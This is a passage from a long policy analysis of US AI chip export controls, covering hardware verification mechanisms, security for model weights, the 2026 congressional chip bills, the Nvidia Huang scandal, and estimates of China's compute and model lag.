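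He cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, metering would become widespread between 2032 and 2034, after the period Amodei considers critical. Adding equipment to existing chips would be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one FlexHEG add-on in less than two years.

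Most of these mechanisms exist only in papers. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests that BIS could phase them in as conditions for exports, beginning with location checks. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce study further methods but does not name metering or FlexHEG. Foster has promised a bill on licences for chips that would go further, but he has not yet introduced it.

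### Protecting data centres and model weights

A developer may use tens of thousands of chips for months to train a model, but the resulting weights are just a set of files. Llama 3.1's weights would take less than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Meta published those weights, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models' weights secret. If China stole them, it would benefit from all the compute used to train them, however strictly the United States had controlled chip exports. The controls could then limit only how many copies of the models China ran.

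In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from coercing employees to tampering with equipment before delivery. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
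| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and hire outsiders to test their defences. It judged that companies could not reach level 5 at the time and expected that they would need help from national security agencies to do so.

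In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model. They correspond roughly to level 3 and are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of Llama 3.1 would take more than nine days to copy, which gives staff time to notice. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but does not show what defences the company has. In February 2026 Anthropic gave level 5 as an example of a standard that a company might be unable to meet alone. No leading developer has publicly shown that it meets level 5.

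Existing legal requirements for weight security are weak. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed security requirements on some data centres abroad. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent theft, and better security does not require China's cooperation or reduce chipmakers' sales. However, it can slow a company's researchers, so a company in a close race may spend less on it than the public would want. It also does not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

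### Groundwork for an international agreement

Many advocates hope these measures will one day help governments enforce a treaty. Each side in a race may be willing to slow down but fear that the other will cheat. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of compliance would ease that fear. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how the United States and China could obtain such evidence from each other.

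Some safety advocates propose that each country first declare its AI chips, which inspectors would count and monitor with cameras to make sure they stayed in place. Data centres would then need to show that nobody was using the declared chips for a forbidden training run. They could do this by accounting for enough of their computing time that too little remained for such a run.

Suppose that a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An H100 that does 400 trillion useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a forbidden run would take about 290,000 chip-days. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 1.8 million chip-days in three months, and its operator would have to account for about 84% of them to rule out a violation there. If better algorithms led governments to lower the limit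 to 10²⁴ operations, that share would rise to more than 98%. Operators could also pool unexplained chip-days from several data centres, so inspectors would have to watch even fairly small ones.

Inspectors could check the accounts by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to gather the evidence without relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and work as follows:

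1. It computes a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data, but does not reveal that data.
2. It sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors. The owner watches the same cable through an optical splitter, to confirm that nothing else leaves.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
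4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns the work, without showing the data to the inspectors.

The device would also overwrite parts of the traffic where either side might hide messages. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not find a secret data centre, and someone could still carry results out by hand unless inspectors guarded the building. But it could work with existing chips, and China would not have to trust a security processor designed in the United States.

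Ansari warns that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed, and that there is little time to build them because chipmaking may spread to more countries. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, arguing that governments can often use physical inspections in place of advanced technology. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new chips. An agreement within the next few years would probably depend on these methods. They would require governments to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings, so the difficulty would be more political than technical.

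The same measures could support a policy without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and strong security for model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could regulate frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. Weight security and chip tracking therefore appeal both to people who want an agreement with China and to people who would rather not depend on one.

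### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that can prove that a company is complying with a treaty can also help a government watch its citizens. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that careless designs could increase surveillance, suppress legitimate activities and expose trade secrets. "Offline licensing" would limit use by requiring a chip to get regular permission to run at full power, and one design would cut the chip's speed to 1% when the licence expired. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a business, a university or much of another country's AI industry. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one authority to hold that power.

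Supporters propose several safeguards. The rules could cover only the largest data centres and exempt phones and personal computers, since high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023. Hardware could report totals or hashes instead of the underlying data. Petrie and his colleagues recommend publishing the secure processor's design so that anyone can check it for hidden functions. They also recommend requiring a majority of a group of governments, or all of them, to approve each licence.

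These safeguards vary in strength. Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Limiting the rules to large data centres works only while legislators keep the threshold high, and they might lower it as small models become more dangerous. Whoever can update FlexHEG's rules to enforce a new treaty could also update them to enforce censorship.

Shared control over licences would do the most to prevent abuse by one government, but it is among the least developed ideas. Ansari considers shared approval of training runs speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens if one government refuses to respond. He considers off-switches more developed, although they still need research. If chipmakers build off-switches before governments agree how to share control of them, the United States will probably control them alone, because it has legal power over the companies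 that design most of these chips.

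## Why did Congress move towards tighter controls in 2026?

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, a year after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous one. The Chip Security Act covers the tracking of exported chips, the AI Overwatch Act covers who may buy or rent chips, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them. None of the three is law yet. Their progress followed President Trump's decision to sell H200s to China, a series of smuggling prosecutions and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

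### The AI Overwatch Act

Negotiators have not published the act's final wording, but Faisal described its main terms on 4 December. It would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already generally refuses licences for these chips, so the ban would change little at first, but it would stop the administration from reversing this policy. BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200 with a single rule in January, and without the act it could do the same for Blackwell at any time. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, BIS could not allow Blackwell sales before the end of June 2028.

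By then Blackwell will be an old design. Nvidia has already begun shipping its successor, Vera Rubin, and the H200 was only one generation behind when Trump agreed to sell it. The ban would therefore keep China a generation or two behind for a while, but it wouldn't settle which chips China may eventually buy. It might also cover only part of the period that Amodei considers critical.

For sales of other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence, but its similar power over large arms sales suggests that this one may be weak. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress cannot easily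 avoid the veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it may not reverse executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto the reversal.

An administration that had just approved a chip sale would probably veto a resolution against it, so the main benefit to Congress would be early warning. That could still matter, because the public learned only in November how many chip sales to companies with Chinese ties BIS had approved by May.

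The act would also limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, a provision supported by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop companies from renting chips in this way, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The department's own rule on rented chips took effect about a week after that report.

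Legislation would still help, because a later administration could withdraw the rule as quickly as this one issued it. A company challenging the rule in court might also cite BIS's earlier view that such rentals were not exports. But the slow pace of legislation is a drawback, as Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared Washington would soon restrict it.

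### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment in China, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. The United States has some leverage over them because it claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology.

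ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so the dispute is about older ones that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with the older machines by exposing each layer several times, though this is slow and spoils more chips. The machines need spare parts and visits from engineers for as long as they run, so a ban on servicing would have hurt China's existing factories, while a ban on sales affects only future ones.

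Negotiators softened this part. Under the version Faisal describes, ASML and similar companies could still service restricted tools in China with the US government's permission. The effect of this change will depend on how many requests officials approve, which is not yet known. ASML has told investors that it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

Most of the provisions leave important choices to the administration.

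| Provision | What Congress would require | What the administration would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Blackwell-class chips | A ban for at least 18 months | Whether to allow sales afterwards |
| Sales of other advanced chips | 30 days for Congress to object | Whether to approve a sale, and probably whether to veto an objection |
| Servicing of restricted machines | US permission | Whether to give it |
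| Tracking of exported chips | Some form of check | Which method to use |

Only the ban on Blackwell-class chips would take a major decision out of the administration's hands.

### From the H200 decision to the defence bill

Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, days after the GAIN AI Act failed. Later that month Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which his committee approved in January. In March Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

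Mast's committee approved the Chip Security Act in the same month that prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says the vote was unanimous. The committee also approved the MATCH Act.

Many bills get through committee but never reach a vote of the full House or Senate. The sponsors avoided this risk by adding their bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In mid-July Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and the other two bills joined it. Chow noted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that Congress was tightening restrictions while the administration was loosening some.

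The House passed its own defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A final version needs wider support, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Chip controls may therefore have looked useful to negotiators, since they are one of the few subjects on which Warren and Banks agree.

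The measures were still far from certain to become law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. The chip bills were in a package of proposed changes to that Senate text. The GAIN AI Act had got further in October 2025, when the full Senate passed it, but negotiators still removed it.

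### The campaigns for and against

In September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had won in 2025 with White House support, so the administration was an obvious place to start. Warren objected publicly and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. A former congressional aide who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that people considered the company the biggest opponent of both the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

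The Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that Anthropic left over the bills, argued that the legislation could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, objected to the use of the defence bill and, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), asked Congress to pass it without provisions that would harm the chip industry. Attaching measures to a must-pass bill does spare them a separate vote, but the same practice had helped chipmakers a year earlier, when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act without a vote.

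ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Anthropic and conservative groups such as American Compass campaigned for the bills by endorsing them, publishing rebuttals and lobbying Congress directly.

ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told Reuters in November that the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard". He thought siding with Nvidia against Congress would now harm the administration. By then Nvidia was involved in a scandal that advocacy groups had not caused.

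### What Huang has confirmed and what others allege

In the autumn of 2026, The New York Times reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The newspaper also reported on a memo to senior US policymakers. According to ABC News' *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026), an Associated Press story, the memo said intelligence indicated she was a spy for China's Ministry of State Security. Her alleged task was to influence Nvidia to make its most advanced chips more available in China.

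Cole (2026) reported in *Who is Alice Huang?* that Huang admitted the affair and that Nvidia opened an investigation. His admission does not confirm the claim about spying.

| Subject | What Huang has confirmed | What others allege | Denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang | He had an affair with her and did not volunteer this to Nvidia's board | Chinese intelligence recruited her to influence Nvidia | China's Foreign Ministry calls the claim unsubstantiated |
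| Megaspeed | Nvidia put it on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 | It diverted chips to China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Smuggling in general | He believes that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China | He lied about it to the public and to investors | Nvidia says it complied with export law |

Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed is also uncertain. C4ADS, a Washington research group, found that she became its controlling shareholder in March 2023. By that November she was no longer listed as a director, and a Singaporean businessman held all her shares. In May 2026 the investment firm Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". This is weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed employee and was published by a short seller, which profits when the share prices of companies it criticises fall.

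Even if she was a spy, that alone would not show that the relationship affected any sale by Nvidia or any decision by the US government. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The political effect was still quick. On 9 November Warren and Banks called on Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act as part of the defence bill. Huang stepped down on 12 November, and the same day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips. He saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on this.

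Lawmakers were also angry with the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. They criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the refusal, and Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

Nvidia reinstated Huang after 11 days. He later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

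### The hearing of 3 December

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China. He said he "regretfully" believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips, and thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers.

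Huang also said he had learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Nvidia's website still listed Megaspeed as a partner in November 2026.

This account is hard to reconcile with Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An investigation does not prove diversion, and he may have believed what he said. But he already knew that the government had doubts about a large customer, and he spoke with far more confidence than that justified. Warren told the hearing that Huang had repeatedly lied. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

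Huang pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, as a sign that the company was acting. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent chips to others, Huang said that knowing the final users was "a real problem" because they were not Nvidia's customers.

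Banks asked Huang about Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, saying the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The $5 million figure is misleading because Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to. He defended selling older chips abroad where the government permits it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". The AI Overwatch Act is closer to Huang's position than to Britt's on this point, since it does not ban such sales outright.

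Tim Scott of South Carolina, chairman of the committee that oversees export controls, endorsed the bills shortly before the hearing at which Huang testified. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Huang's public testimony therefore cannot explain Scott's decision, though the previous month's scandal might.

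As of 4 December, Bloomberg expected negotiators to release the defence bill within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. Trump will probably sign, but he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over chips.

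The administration has not publicly committed to the bills, but they may not require it to give up much. A White House spokesman said after the hearing that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies", which is consistent with a ban on Blackwell sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the older chips need no further restrictions is also consistent with that ban, as long as Congress leaves the H200 to case-by-case licensing. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

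### Why 2026 went differently from 2025

Safety advocates and China hawks campaigned together in both 2025 and 2026, despite opposition from Nvidia. Their alliance alone cannot explain why leaders dropped one bill in 2025 and accepted three in 2026.

The H200 decision gave the bills' sponsors a specific policy to oppose, which helps explain the timing of the AI Overwatch Act. It explains less about what Congress did in the autumn, because few H200s had reached China by July and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. The halt may have made the bills easier to pass. Nvidia had told investors to expect no more revenue from China, so it had less to lose from a ban than in 2025, when Huang was still pushing for access to the Chinese market.

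The smuggling prosecutions mattered most for the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had argued that nobody was smuggling its chips, which was difficult to maintain as one defendant after another appeared in court. But smuggling is a weaker reason for the Blackwell ban, which concerns sales that the government would have approved.

The scandal probably did most to change the minds of congressional leaders. Johnson spoke of a consensus on the day Huang stepped down, and Scott declared his support three weeks later. Still, the three bills had been in the Senate's package since July, months before the press reported on Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. The scandal improved their chances of surviving the final negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had died. If the bills had not already been written, lawmakers who wanted to respond in November would have had little time to write them.

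Public opinion is harder to assess. Warren said in her opening statement that Americans had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" on AI (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). She was talking about regulating AI generally, and people can want that without having a view on chip exports. She separated the two, saying that she had not met a single American, whatever their opinion of AI regulation, who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI. Scott spoke of a race that the United States must not lose. In their opening statements, neither senator gave the safety movement's reason for the controls, that a longer lead might leave time to make AI safe.

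The safety groups may still have influenced Congress, since meetings with congressional staff leave few public records and technical advice may shape a bill without being mentioned in a hearing. Their contribution is easiest to see in the Chip Security Act, because in 2024, before Senator Cotton introduced the bill, IAPS had explained how to verify a chip's location. The Blackwell ban needed no such research. Hawks in both chambers sponsored it, and it would probably have reached the defence bill without the safety groups.

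## Have export controls slowed Chinese AI?

Congress moved to tighten the controls in 2026 without settled evidence of the earlier controls' effects. Whether they have slowed Chinese AI depends on whether one looks at China's supply of compute, its chip industry or the quality of its models. In late 2026, China was far behind the United States in compute and chipmaking but only months behind in models.

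### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States. About 10% was in China, including chips China makes itself.

These shares are based on where chips are located, but their users may be in another country. ByteDance and Alibaba use large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and its neighbours, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), and a count by location credits those chips to Southeast Asia. Epoch AI also left rented chips out of its estimate of smuggling, so nobody has a good figure for the total compute available to Chinese companies.

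The gap between individual sites can be wider still. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost about $6.4 billion and has the nominal computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about five times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

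### How fast China builds its own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a useful guide to the country's progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in trillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
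| Memory bandwidth of the same chip (GB/s) | 4,000 (the 950DT version) | 8,000 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful, so its total output of compute is under 4% of Nvidia's. But the two companies' chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which makes Huawei's more competitive for running models than for training them.

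Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory explain much of this gap. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and fits about half as many transistors into the same area. The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used Korean memory and processing dies from TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

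In December 2025, AI Frontiers cited industry analysts who expected Huawei's chip production to fall in 2026 unless it found new foreign HBM. But Epoch AI estimates that production nearly doubled, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. Half of the 2026 chips use slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM, which got Huawei around the shortage but makes those chips suitable for fewer jobs. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but this could also prove wrong if Huawei finds similar workarounds.

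### How good China's models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap with American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it came third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggested that the lead American policymakers had counted on might have disappeared. But British and American government testers found the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the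 newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

By early December the American lead looked large again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先*, an essay by the AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) on why American models are ahead again. Part of the change came from the index itself, which Artificial Analysis had revised in late October to add harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it measures whether a model can work on long, difficult tasks.

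Other measures give much smaller gaps. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%. Such a percentage can mislead, because on a test where the leader scores 97%, a rival with 94% makes twice as many mistakes. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an earlier American model within 93 days, though it still trailed the best ones. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a larger gap of up to nine months.

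Even a well-defined gap in scores converts only roughly into months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so an 8-point gap would normally equal about seven months. In early 2026 it measured a gap of that size between the best closed models and open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, but put the lag at only four months because the leaders had recently improved so fast. A lag of roughly four to nine months fits most of the 2026 evidence, and the newest tests point towards the upper end.

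### Turning a compute gap into time

A seven-fold shortage of compute sounds worse than a seven-month delay. To compare them, suppose that the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and that the follower has 1/*k* as much. The leader had the follower's present amount *t* years ago, where

*g*^*t* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower has a fifth as much, *t* is ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.2 years.

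The right growth rate depends on which measure of compute is used. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the same rate for the world's total stock of AI compute. Training compute has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. The table gives the lag in years.

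| Growth of the leader's compute | National totals (*k* = 7.2) | Horinger and Colossus 2 (*k* = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.3 times a year | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 times a year | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In August 2024 the world's largest data centre, a Google site, had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure for Horinger in November 2026, 2.2 years later, is nearly the same. Horinger may have reached that size earlier, though, and it may not be the largest cluster available to a Chinese developer.

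So China is about one and a half to three years behind in hardware, yet its models are less than a year behind. Better algorithms probably explain much of the difference. A Chinese developer with the compute that American companies had in 2024 does not have to use the methods of 2024. If *a* is again the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and both countries know the same methods, the lag in models becomes:

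*t* = ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

EA Crux Project cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so *a* is about 2.8. With *k* at 7.2 and *g* at 3.3, the lag falls from 1.7 years to about 11 months. The estimate gives a range of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time, which would put the lag between 8 and 13 months. The lag would be longer if American companies kept their best methods secret.

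Smuggled and rented chips reduce the lag further by making *k* smaller. On the same assumptions, each doubling of the compute that Chinese developers can use shortens the lag by nearly four months. If chips missing from the national totals doubled China's usable compute, the lag would be about seven months, the same as the average Epoch AI measured. The match is partly luck, because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. National totals are also a crude guide to what any one developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading American developers use only part of their country's supply.

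Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also save compute. The most valuable outputs are now records of how a leading model worked through a task, rather than short answers. For example, a record of repairing a large program shows how the model found the fault, tried a solution, ran the tests and started again. A developer who collects many such records can train a weaker model to work similarly without repeating all the trial and error that produced the stronger one.

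In February 2026, Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Qi recounts. In September it described a larger operation. These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and the companies have not confirmed all the details. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique and treats the American accusations as politics. A widely accepted technique may still break a supplier's terms of use, so both descriptions can be accurate. The number of exchanges is evidence that somebody found Claude's outputs valuable, but it doesn't measure how many months they saved.

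### Signs that the controls hurt

Chinese developers have complained for years about limited access to chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told a conference in Beijing that "the gap is actually widening", according to MEXC's *Top China AI researchers say the tech gap with the U.S* (2026). Companies that want subsidies or permission to import chips have reason to stress a shortage. But they also need to reassure investors, and admitting weakness in public makes that harder.

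Chinese chips have not filled the gap left by export controls. Technology analyst Paul Triolo said of Chinese developers that "they can't get the volume", in a report carried by Egypt Independent. Supply is a bigger problem than price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calculates that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price, but Huawei could supply fewer of them.

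Training on Chinese chips has also been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. AI Frontiers attributes the lower reliability of Chinese chips to less mature software, and notes that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. That figure shows that developers strongly preferred American chips and still had enough of them under the controls to train 100 models.

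### Signs that China adapted

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that the controls failed. It trained V3 and R1, the models that startled investors in January 2025, on Nvidia's H800. V3's final training run used only 2,048 of these chips for about two months, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made better use of the H800's slowed chip-to-chip connections.

This shows that good engineering can make up for a lot of missing hardware. It is weaker evidence about the controls now in force, because BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023. Chips also last for years, so a ban affects a country's models gradually, as its old stock falls behind what rivals can buy.

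The wider Chinese industry changed too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers made their own copies of public software projects for language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and 0.012 per American one. After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to compressing models and running them efficiently. Open models suit a country short of chips because outside programmers improve them and foreign users run them on their own hardware. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts the American emphasis on vast computing power with the strategy of China, which is partly constrained by export controls.

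The timing does not prove that the controls caused these changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and it would have quickly drawn Chinese programmers to language models anyway. Beijing had also been promoting open-source software since well before 2022. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association with American policy. Cheap methods would also have attracted companies with little money, whatever the United States did.

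Domestic chips are slowly becoming good enough for training. Zhipu built its GLM-5 model on them, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats Meituan's claim as unverified. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. The state has paid for much of this progress. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

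### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

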